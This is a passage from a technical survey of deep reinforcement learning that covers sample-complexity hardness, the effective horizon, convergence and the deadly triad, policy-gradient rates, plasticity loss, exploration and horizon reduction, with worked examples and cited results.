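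Weaker assumptions about what the learner can represent don't guarantee efficient learning. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that representing the best policy's Q-function isn't enough when the data cover only part of the problem, even if the candidate functions can also represent every Bellman update. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) shows that learning can be computationally intractable when the features represent the Q-functions of only some policies.

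In practice, nobody can check most of these conditions for a camera-equipped robot. Even the assumption that the correct Q-function is among the candidates is a strong one, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the theory. When that assumption is false, errors can compound from one Bellman update to the next. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) add that no features are known to give linear dynamics for realistic tasks, and that the eluder dimension, a popular complexity measure, can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network.

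### Why deep methods work on some benchmarks

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied why deep reinforcement learning can succeed despite such a bad worst case. They used 155 deterministic environments with 3 to 18 actions and 10 to 200 steps: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen video games and 33 on small grid worlds. They listed every state, up to tens of millions per environment, to compute theoretical bounds exactly. They then trained DQN and PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, for 5 million steps on each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

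In about two-thirds of the environments, the agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would give the highest return if every later action were random. This was true of 80 of the 95 environments that PPO solved, but only 24 of the 60 that it didn't.

The researchers built an algorithm on this idea. At each step it tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, continues at random $m$ times after each sequence, and averages the returns. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, this takes about $H^2A^km$ samples. The effective horizon is defined so that it absorbs both $k$ and $m$:

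$$H_{\text{eff}} = k + \log_A m, \qquad \text{samples} = H^2A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$$

using the values of $k$ and $m$ that make it smallest while still finding an optimal policy at least half the time.

The effective horizon is about as long as the full horizon if only one sequence of actions earns a reward. It is short if every correct action earns a point, even when all the points arrive at the end, because a correct action followed by random play still scores higher on average. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives an upper bound of about 180 million samples needed for learning. The worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ samples, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

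The researchers compared how well different bounds predicted PPO's results. For each bound, the table gives the correlation between two rankings of the environments, one by the bound and one by the number of samples PPO needed.

| What the bound depends on | Correlation | Typical error factor | Success or failure predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and full horizon (worst case) | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
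| States × actions × horizon | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Episodes of random play needed to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Steps ahead for which rewards must count | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

The number of states was therefore a poor predictor of which environments would be hard for PPO. The effective horizon was a much better one, but its advantage depends on the algorithm. For DQN it also predicted success correctly in 86% of cases, but two of the older bounds reached 85%, and always predicting success would have been right about 75% of the time. These percentages somewhat overstate the accuracy of all the bounds, because the researchers chose the best cutoff for each after seeing the results.

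A deterministic environment also allows an agent to succeed by memorising one sequence of actions. A follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, used the same environments but gave each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. It introduced SQIRL, an algorithm that replaces the earlier simple averages with a neural network that estimates the returns of random play. SQIRL solved 69 environments, against 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85% of those that both other methods solved and none that both failed on. SQIRL needed much more tuning than the others, so it is mainly useful for explaining why deep RL succeeds on many benchmarks, where exploring at random and looking a few steps ahead is enough.

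Conserva and colleagues found that the explanation is incomplete. They trained DQN on many variants of four kinds of game and tried to predict its results from the effective horizon, two other measures, and the type of game and input. Together these explained only 9% of the variation in its results. When they analysed the two types of input separately, they could explain 60% for agents that received the state as a list of numbers, but only 30% for agents that received images.

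Images contain far more numbers, but they weren't always harder to learn from. DQN did worse with images in a simple grid world and better with them in versions of Freeway and Breakout with millions of states. The study covers only four kinds of game, and its linear models may miss more complicated relationships. Still, it shows that a task with the same states, actions and rewards can be much harder for one agent than for another because they observe it differently.

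### Handling large action spaces

Large action spaces also cause a computational problem. DQN has one output per action and compares them all before each move, which works for 18 joystick moves but not for 19.5 million arm commands.

The usual solution for motor control is an actor–critic method. In DDPG, one such method, the actor outputs one number per joint. The critic's estimate changes smoothly with these numbers, so the algorithm can calculate which small adjustment to each would raise the estimate and train the actor to make it. Another option is to keep the 11 settings but choose each joint's setting separately, which takes 7 × 11 = 77 outputs. The random choices for each joint are then independent, so the policy can't, for example, pick at random between moving two joints left together and moving both right.

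Planning methods can consider a small sample of actions instead of all of them. MuZero normally searches every available action. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) changed it to search a few actions drawn from its current policy and to correct for the ones left out. In Go, which has 362 possible actions, 50 samples gave nearly the same playing strength as searching every action. In Ms. Pacman, which has 18 actions, three samples were nearly as good as all 18, but two weren't enough.

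The same method, Sampled MuZero, learned to control a simulated humanoid with 56 action dimensions. Even three settings per dimension would give about $5 \times 10^{26}$ possible actions. Sampled MuZero outperformed earlier results on these tasks with less than a tenth of the interaction with the environment, although the researchers ran it only once per task.

Some large action spaces, such as combinations of items, are discrete and have no obvious order. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) has the actor output a point in a continuous space and evaluates a sample of the real actions near it. The noise in its policy updates doesn't grow with the number of actions, but its guarantee of improvement applies to tasks whose action space has useful structure. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) generates complex actions with a diffusion model,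 the type of network behind many image generators. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, adapts an actor–critic algorithm to choose among about a million discrete actions.

A large action space is thus often manageable if the agent can tell which actions are worth considering. Other difficulties common in real systems remain, such as delays and missing observations. When Hubert and colleagues tested Sampled MuZero on simulated tasks with such complications, its score on a humanoid task fell from 289 in the easy version to 109 in the medium version and 1.2 in the hard version, where none of the three rival methods scored above 1.4.

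## What convergence means and why deep methods can fail to converge

The third premise of the standard account, that training may not settle on a good policy, combines several claims. A researcher who writes that a method converges may mean any of the following:

- its value estimates settle
- its policy settles
- the policy it settles on is optimal
- it gets there in a feasible time

A method can do some of these without the others. If an agent's estimates for two actions grow from 10 and 5 to 1,000 and 500, its values are diverging, but it still prefers the same action. If two estimates are nearly tied, tiny changes in value can keep flipping the policy. A policy can also stop changing while it still performs poorly. Irpan describes a simulated two-legged robot that earned reward for moving forwards and learned to flip onto its back and travel that way. He guesses that it first found that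 falling forwards earned more reward than standing still, then built each new habit on the last.

### The guarantee for Q-learning with a table

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the algorithm's estimates converge to the optimal Q-function with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and its rewards have upper and lower limits.
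- The agent keeps a separate table entry for every state–action pair.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ used in successive updates are below 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

The infinite sum lets an estimate move any distance from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes random errors average out. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both requirements, since their sum grows without limit but their squares add up to about 0.64. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second requirement, so in a random environment the estimates keep fluctuating.

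The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card in the deck records one step of the agent's experience, with the newest card on top. To play an action in some state, the player goes down the deck looking for cards that match that state and action. At each match, the player uses the card with a probability equal to its step size, and otherwise continues down. The reward and next state on the card used become the result of the action. Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's current table always holds the optimal values for this game. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment, so the table's values approach the correct ones.

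The theorem covers the first three kinds of convergence, since an agent with the correct Q-function can act optimally. It gives no bound on how long learning takes. Any policy can gather the data as long as it keeps visiting every state-action pair, so off-policy learning converges when the Q-values are stored in a table.

Deep methods violate most of these conditions. A camera image rarely contains the whole state, a robot can't try every action in every state even once, and practitioners often keep the step size fixed. The most serious violation is replacing the table with a network. The proof requires each update to change only one entry, but updating a network's shared weights changes many estimates at once. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table.

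### The deadly triad

A two-state example from 1997 shows how value estimates can fail to converge. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is 0, so both states are worth 0. The agent estimates both values with a single weight $w$, giving the first state a value of $w$ and the second $2w$, so the correct weight is 0.

Suppose the agent updates only on the transition from the first state to the second. The target for the first state is the reward plus the discounted value of the second, or $0 + \gamma \cdot 2w$, so the update is

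$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = w\,[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)]$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, and after 100 updates it is more than 11,000 times its starting value. Raising the first state's value raises the second's by twice as much, so the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. $w$ diverges whenever $\gamma$ is above one half and $w$ doesn't start at 0.

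Three ingredients together cause the divergence, and Sutton and Barto call the combination the deadly triad:

- *Function approximation.* With a table, the second state's value would stay fixed, and the first would settle at $\gamma$ times that value.
- *Bootstrapping.* If the agent used the actual return of 0 as its target, each update would multiply $w$ by 0.9, and the weight would shrink towards 0. Some robot systems avoid bootstrapping altogether.
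- *Off-policy data.* An agent that learned from the states in the proportions it actually visited them would update the second state several times for each update of the first, which would pull $w$ back to 0.

According to Murphy, basic bootstrapping with a linear approximation converges to a good estimate of the value function if the data are on-policy. With a neural network, learning can be unstable even with on-policy data.

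DQN has all three ingredients, and its target network doesn't fully solve the problem. In the two-state example, the frozen copy keeps the target fixed, so $w$ approaches 1.98 times the copy's weight. The next refresh copies this larger weight and the process repeats, so the weight still diverges, but more slowly.

### How often deep networks diverge

DQN learned many Atari games despite the triad, so van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often divergence happens in practice (*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, 2018). They trained DQN variants with 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, with three runs of about 20 million frames for each combination and game. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so every correct value had to lie between −100 and 100. They called any estimate outside that range soft divergence.

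No run's estimates grew without limit, but soft divergence was common, affecting 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which had no target network. Estimates often passed a million and then fell back below 100. When the researchers added a second adjustable weight to the two-state example, its values also grew at first and then returned to 0. A more flexible function can therefore sometimes recover where a simpler one would diverge.

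Changing each part of the triad affected the rate of soft divergence.

| Method and change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning: bootstrap after 10 steps instead of 1 | 94% | 21% |
| Q-learning: larger network instead of a small one | 53% | 67% |
| Q-learning: replay strongly favours surprising transitions | 52% | 77% |
| Double Q-learning: replay strongly favours surprising transitions | 2% | 23% |

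Waiting longer before bootstrapping helped because more of the target came from real rewards. Favouring surprising transitions hurt because it moved the training data further from what the agent would normally encounter. Larger networks were less stable with plain Q-learning, although the researchers had expected them to be more stable because they can store values more separately. The best-scoring agents still used larger networks.

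Runs with soft divergence usually scored worse, but some agents with estimates around 1,000 played fairly well, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The percentages include runs with deliberately extreme settings, so they overstate how often a well-chosen setup diverges.

### Overestimation

Q-learning has another source of error, which can make divergence worse. Its target uses the highest of several estimates, which is likely to be too high by chance. Suppose 18 actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be about 1.8 on average. Bootstrapping passes this error back to earlier states, where it can build up over many steps.

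Double Q-learning reduces the error by using one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it. An action that looks good to the first network by chance is less likely to look equally good to the second. In the version for DQN, the current network chooses and the target network evaluates:

$$\text{target} = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{target}}\big(S_{t+1}, \arg\max_a Q(S_{t+1},a)\big)$$

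Double Q-learning both corrects overestimation and bootstraps from a separate network. To separate the two effects, van Hasselt and colleagues also tested a version with the networks' roles reversed, which reduces overestimation but still bootstraps from the network it is updating. This version diverged softly in 33% of runs, about half the rate of plain Q-learning. Ordinary double Q-learning did so in about 10%, so both remedies helped.

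Actor–critic methods often train two critics and use the lower estimate. This counteracts overestimation but, like double Q-learning, doesn't remove the triad.

### What policy gradients guarantee

The policy gradient increases expected return directly, so a method that uses real returns instead of a bootstrapped critic avoids the triad. It can still get stuck or take extremely long. The clearest results are for a softmax policy with a table, which keeps one number $\theta(s,a)$ for each state–action pair and turns these numbers into probabilities:

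$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\theta(s,b)}}$$

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) that such a policy converges to an optimal one. The proof assumes exact gradients, small enough steps and a nonzero chance of starting in each state. Before this proof, the general guarantee was only that policy gradient methods reach a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be optimal.

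How fast it converges depends heavily on how likely the policy is to choose the best action. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, illustrate this with one state and three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Each update changes an action's number by

$$\eta\,\pi(a)\,[r(a) - \bar r]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the best action gains fastest and training soon succeeds. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the second-best action gains more than four times as fast as the best one. The policy moves towards the second-best action, and progress becomes slow because the best action is rare and only slightly better.

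For a single state, Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall in reward after $t$ updates is at most $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. If $c$ is 0.01, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes 100,000 updates. They also proved that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, makes convergence exponentially fast. But the policy then converges to the best compromise between reward and randomness, not to the policy with the highest reward.

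With many states, convergence can take so long that the guarantee is useless. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems with at most three actions per state in which the number of updates is at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that the paper doesn't specify. This holds even with exact gradients, equal initial probabilities for all actions and an equal chance of starting in each state. The main states form a chain, and each takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 updates, the third takes about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

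The natural policy gradient avoids this slowdown by adjusting each step for how much it changes the action probabilities, so rare actions don't slow learning. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it comes within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates, however many states there are. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is 20,000 updates. PPO is based on the same idea, which Li and colleagues see as one explanation for its success. However, the bound is on the number of updates with exact gradients, and a real agent has to estimate each gradient from many samples.

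The guarantees also weaken when the policy is not stored as a table. If the policy is a softmax of a weighted sum of features, there can be exponentially many local maxima in the worst case, according to *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025). *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) gives a fast convergence rate for policies with linear features and an entropy bonus, but PPO with a neural network has no proof of convergence.

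### Primacy bias

Other failures come from the way a network changes during training. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that too much training on early data can ruin later learning. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method for continuous control, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to run. They updated one agent 100,000 times on its first 100 samples before resuming normal training. The agent never recovered, even after almost a million new samples.

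A second experiment tested whether the problem was the data or the network. An agent that made nine updates per sample performed badly. The researchers gave its stored experience to a new agent with the same design but fresh weights, and that agent improved quickly. The failing agent had collected useful data but couldn't learn from it.

To remedy this, they periodically reset some or all of the network's weights while keeping the replay buffer. Resets raised SAC's average score, taken over the middle half of the results, from 501 to 656 on a set of simulated control tasks. The score dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well removed the benefit and seriously harmed performance.

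Nikishin and colleagues blamed overfitting to early experience. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment on a different task and found another explanation. An overfitted network should be accurate on the data it has seen, but their network gave wildly inflated values even for those data. Some agents eventually recovered, after a long time unlearning the inflated values.

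The inflation seems to start with actions missing from the data. Bootstrapping uses the network's estimates for these actions, and the optimiser's momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, amplifies the errors. When the researchers pushed the policy towards actions in the buffer, the values diverged much less. Using the lower of two critics' estimates wasn't enough to prevent the inflation.

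Hussing and colleagues got much better results with a one-line change to the critic. They divided the vector of features feeding its last layer by the vector's length, so that the length was always 1. The two-state example shows why this can help. Scaling both features to 1 gives both states the value $w$, and each update then shrinks $w$ by 0.1% instead of increasing it by 9.8%. In the repeated experiment, the change stopped the divergence completely, and the agent began learning at once. On 15 control tasks, an agent with this change and 8 updates per sample performed about as well as one with resets and 32 updates. These results suggest that much of the primacy bias is the old problem of diverging values.

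### Loss of plasticity

Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn, even without bootstrapping. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling apart two new kinds of object. The networks classified up to 88% of images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model or worse, although the tasks were no harder.

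The same researchers trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO. When they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the ant learned well until the first change and then did worse and worse. More surprisingly, its performance also collapsed when the friction stayed the same. It improved for about 3 million steps, but by 20 million it failed in every episode. A robot making ten decisions a second would reach 3 million steps in about three and a half days.

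Most of the network's units had become inactive by then, and its weights had kept growing. Penalising large weights reduced the problem. Adding continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of little-used units at every step, worked better still, and the agent with both largely kept its ability to learn.

Researchers haven't agreed on an underlying cause. *AltNet* (2025) calls the precise cause unknown, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two mechanisms that arise because each round of training starts from the weights left by the last. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of randomness in the policy has a significant effect for PPO.

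Real sensors add noise, which can make these problems worse. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three simulated control tasks. Even mild observation noise badly impaired SAC on the two harder tasks. Resets helped on both, and their overall advantage grew with the noise. But at the highest noise level, no remedy helped on the humanoid walking task. In the hardest conditions, the main cause of failure was diverging value estimates, not gradual loss of plasticity.

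### Differences between identical runs

Instability also makes results depend on luck. In 2018, Irpan reported training an agent ten times to balance a pendulum, changing only the random seed. The agent observed three numbers and controlled one, and its reward rose steadily as the pendulum approached vertical. Three of the ten runs failed. He wrote that "a 30% failure rate counts as working". He argued that an agent lucky enough to find good actions early collects better data and improves faster, while an unlucky one increasingly predicts that no action will help.

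Irpan also summarises *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, a 2018 paper in which Henderson and colleagues found that multiplying every reward by a constant could significantly change performance, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. Different implementations of the same algorithm also gave different results with the same settings. Five runs might not be enough for a comparison, because two groups of five with identical settings could appear significantly different. The later study of repeated Atari runs shows that the problem persisted in 2021.

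This makes failures hard to diagnose for someone developing a robot. Irpan expected to reproduce an algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took him six because of several software bugs. A failed run could be the result of a bug, bad settings or bad luck, and repeating it to find out requires more samples.

### Newer ways to stabilise training

Recent work has made training more stable by changing the network, the way it learns values, or the size of its updates. One common change is layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard average and spread. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows et al., 2024) proved that combining layer normalisation with a penalty on large weights can make bootstrapped learning converge, even with off-policy data and no replay buffer or target network.

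Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a fixed measure of error, but bootstrapped updates don't follow the slope of any such measure. Gallici and colleagues identify a condition under which the average update always moves the weights closer to a point where they stop changing. Off-policy data and the network's nonlinearity can each violate this condition, and their method controls both.

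The guarantee assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy and therefore its data. It also requires shrinking step sizes, like the theorem for tables. The weights may not converge to a point that gives the correct values, so the result doesn't guarantee a good policy.

The researchers built these ideas into PQN, a simplified version of DQN. PQN converged on a standard example in which ordinary off-policy learning diverges. It was competitive with Rainbow on Atari and up to 50 times faster than DQN. Normalisation alone may not explain these results, because PQN also relies less on bootstrapping, with targets that combine returns over several steps. It replaces the replay buffer with many copies of the environment running at once, which few robot projects could afford.

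Other researchers have removed the buffer without using parallel copies. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) showed that DQN and SAC fail when they must discard each sample after one use. It also introduced a family of algorithms that, according to *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learn reliably with one shared set of settings. Normalising observations and network layers is important in such methods. Streaming methods have trained real robots from scratch to reach for targets and navigate a room, but *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) notes that walking on four legs and handling objects remain harder and inefficient to learn this way.

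Another approach changes how the network learns values. Normally it outputs one number and trains to reduce the squared difference from the target, so a target 1,000 away from the estimate pushes it 1,000 times as hard as a target 1 away. *Stop Regressing* (2024) treats the task as classification. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible values, and its estimate is the average of those values weighted by probability. This limits the effect of very wrong targets and prevents estimates from growing beyond the chosen range, though they can still be wrong within it. The change improved performance in several domains and made larger networks easier to train, mainly because it coped better with noisy and changing targets. Bordne and Biedenkapp report that on Atari the advantage depended on randomness in the agent's actions.

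Combining remedies doesn't always help. *V-Simba* (2026) uses layer normalisation with a similar change to value learning to stabilise control from images. But when Bordne and Biedenkapp added layer normalisation to an agent with resets, the agent did worse at every level of observation noise. Dohare and colleagues found that popular normalisation methods increased loss of plasticity in their tests. So a remedy that keeps values from diverging can leave a network less able to learn, and developers still have to test combinations on their own task.

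## Rare rewards and long tasks

The second premise of the standard account also said that the need for samples grows with the horizon, the number of decisions over which an agent must count an action's consequences. Long tasks cause three separate problems:

- *Exploration.* The agent may never come across the reward.
- *Credit assignment.* If it does, it has to work out which of its earlier actions earned the reward.
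- *Error accumulation.* Its value estimates can get worse with every step between them and the reward.

A long task doesn't always have all three. Freeway, for example, is easy to explore because random play after a good move still tends to score higher than random play after a worse one.

### The combination lock

Exploration is hardest when only one sequence of actions earns a reward. Suppose a lock has 30 positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent to the next position, while the other ends the episode. The agent earns a reward only if it also chooses the correct action at the last position.

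An agent that acts at random opens the lock on average once in $2^{30}$ episodes, or about 1.07 billion. Its episodes last only two steps on average, but at ten decisions a second it would still need almost seven years. The ε-greedy rule does not help, because all the estimates are equal until the agent finds the reward.

An agent that seeks out untried actions does far better. It repeats the actions that worked before, then tries a new one at the furthest position it has reached. A wrong guess ends the episode but reveals the right action. In the worst case, the agent fails 30 times and succeeds on the 31st attempt, after 495 steps or about 50 seconds. For a lock with $H$ positions, the worst case is $H(H+3)/2$ steps, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of steps instead of squaring it.

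This works because the lock has only 30 states and the agent recognises each of them. If chance affects where actions lead, the agent has to repeat its experiments, but the number of samples it needs can still be polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. Remembering visited states doesn't help in the binary tree that Du and colleagues used, because every sequence of moves leads to a different state.

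### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration. The player searches underground rooms for keys and treasure. Reaching the first key, worth 100 points, takes a long series of climbs and jumps past a rolling skull, and most mistakes cost a life. The 2015 version of DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames, while the human tester scored more than 4,000.

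One remedy is to pay the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. If $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, the agent receives a bonus such as

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Exact counts are useless for Atari screens, which rarely repeat pixel for pixel. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained a model to predict how likely each screen was. They estimated a count from how much that probability rose after the agent saw the screen once more. With this bonus, an agent reached 15 rooms within 50 million frames, compared with two rooms without it. It averaged about 3,400 points after 100 million frames.

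Random network distillation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2018, measures novelty without counting. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. Its predictions are less accurate for new screens than for familiar ones, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. The agent averaged about 8,150 points, above the human score, but it used almost 2 billion frames, or about a year of play, from 128 copies of the game.

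The novelty bonus for a promising area fades as the agent visits it, and the agent may then forget how to get back. Go-Explore, which Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019, addresses this by keeping an archive of the states it has found. It returns to one of them, explores from there at random, and adds any new states to the archive. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged more than 43,000 points without game-specific knowledge, and more than 650,000 when the researchers gave it information such as the character's position.

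Go-Explore's exploration phase took over a billion frames and relied on the emulator's ability to restore a saved state exactly. A robot that drops a cup can't restore the kitchen to its earlier state. A second phase trained a network to repeat the best sequences despite random disturbances. A later version of Go-Explore trained a policy to return to saved states instead of restoring them, but this requires the agent to learn the route.

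Agent57, the system that needed 78 billion frames to beat the human score on all 57 games, doesn't restore states either. It trains a family of policies, some seeking novelty and others seeking reward, and learns which to use at each stage of training. It scored about 9,400 on Montezuma's Revenge, far below Go-Explore.

### Reward shaping

A designer can also make reward easier to find by giving some for partial progress. This method, called reward shaping, can change what the agent learns to do.

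Suppose an agent earns 10 for reaching a goal and 1 for each step towards it, with no penalty for moving away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, stepping forwards and backwards forever is worth about 50, so the agent does better by never arriving. Researchers in the 1990s ran into this problem when they rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and it learned to ride in circles. Irpan describes a robot arm that was meant to lift a block but was rewarded for the height of the block's bottom face, so it learned to tip the block over.

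In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that one form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds this bonus to each transition:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, a step towards the goal earns 1 and a step away loses 1, so going in a circle earns nothing. With discounting, the bonuses along any path still cancel except at its two ends. So if final states have a potential of 0, all policies starting from the same state receive the same total bonus.

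The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the potential will help the agent learn. A potential based on straight-line distance can lead an agent into a dead end and slow its learning. The designer also needs a way to measure progress, which is hard to define for a chore like tidying a room.

### Which action earned the reward

Even after an agent finds a reward, it may be hard to work out which of its actions led to it. Suppose the agent picks up a key, spends 1,000 steps on other things, and then opens a door worth 10 points. If each of those steps adds a random reward with a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of about 32, which makes the key's effect hard to see. The agent would need roughly 80 episodes with the key and 80 without it before the difference in average reward reached two standard errors.

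Discounting doesn't solve the problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the door's 10 points are worth only 0.0004 when the agent picks up the key. With $\gamma = 0.999$, they are worth 3.7, but the return also includes much more of the noise from the steps in between.

Bootstrapping avoids much of this noise because each update compares neighbouring states instead of averaging over everything that happens between the key and the door. But the door's value has to pass back through 1,000 estimates, and each can add an error.

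### How errors build up

If every target is too high by $\epsilon$, the error at a state $D$ steps from the end is

$$\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \dots + \gamma^{D-1}\epsilon = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

With an error of $\epsilon$ at every step, the discounted total over 1,000 steps is about $100\epsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $632\epsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.999$. Raising the discount factor to give distant rewards more weight therefore lets more error accumulate. Q-learning tends to overestimate, so its errors cancel less than errors in both directions would.

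*Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a technical blog post, describes a test on chains of 2, 8 and 32 states with a reward only at the end. A small neural network had enough capacity to represent the correct values almost exactly. But its errors were larger and less stable on the longer chains, though the test used only one run per chain.

Repeated updates remove these errors when values are stored in a table, but because of the deadly triad, they aren't guaranteed to do so when a network estimates the values. It was therefore unclear whether enough data and computing power would eliminate the problem in practice.

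### A test with a billion recorded steps

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four simulated robot tasks. In one, an arm had to move up to eight cubes into place. In two others, it had to solve "Lights Out" puzzles with 20 or 24 buttons, in which pressing a button also switches the lights around it. In the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. Each task had five test goals, and the agent earned reward only for reaching the goal.

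The researchers made everything except the length of the tasks as easy as they could. The agents learned offline, only from recordings of scripted robots doing random things such as moving cubes or pressing buttons, so the agents didn't have to explore. They received exact positions instead of camera images. The datasets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion steps, and the largest was about 1,000 times the usual size. A robot making ten decisions a second would take more than three years to record a billion steps.

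None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion steps, and none ever succeeded with the eight cubes. The methods were flow behavioural cloning, which only imitates the recorded actions; implicit Q-learning (IQL); contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL); and a version of soft actor-critic that stays close to the recorded behaviour (SAC+BC).

More data often stopped helping long before that. On the 20-button puzzle, IQL scored 20% with 10 million steps, 20% with 100 million and 19% with a billion. It solved one of the five goals almost every time and never solved the others. Using networks up to 35 times larger or training for five times as long wasn't enough to master the tasks. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the recordings and the code didn't cause the failures.

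Tasks with fewer objects are also simpler in other ways, so Park and colleagues used a combination lock to isolate the effect of the horizon. In their version, a wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and the agent loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the end. They used locks with 256 to 4,096 positions and data that covered every position and action evenly.

One experiment compared ordinary DQN with a version that adds up 64 steps of recorded reward before bootstrapping. On the longest combination-lock task, value has to pass through about 4,096 estimates in ordinary DQN but only 64 in the 64-step version. The correct Q-function is the same for both.

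As the locks got longer, ordinary DQN's success rate fell faster than the other version's. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's targets were wrong, so its estimates were much further from the correct values, especially at positions far from the end. A larger network or a lower learning rate made little difference.

The 64-step version had an advantage in its training data, but that alone doesn't explain the gap. Half its data consisted of 64 correct actions in a row, whereas ordinary DQN learned from single steps. Yet ordinary DQN did even worse when trained on the 64-step data.

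### Ways to shorten the horizon

The 64-step version uses an $n$-step return as its target:

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n \max_a Q(S_{t+n},a)$$

This divides the number of bootstrapping steps by $n$, but an action's target value then depends partly on what the recorded agent happened to do over the next $n-1$ steps. If that agent picked up the right cube and then dropped it, the method may assign too low a value to picking it up.

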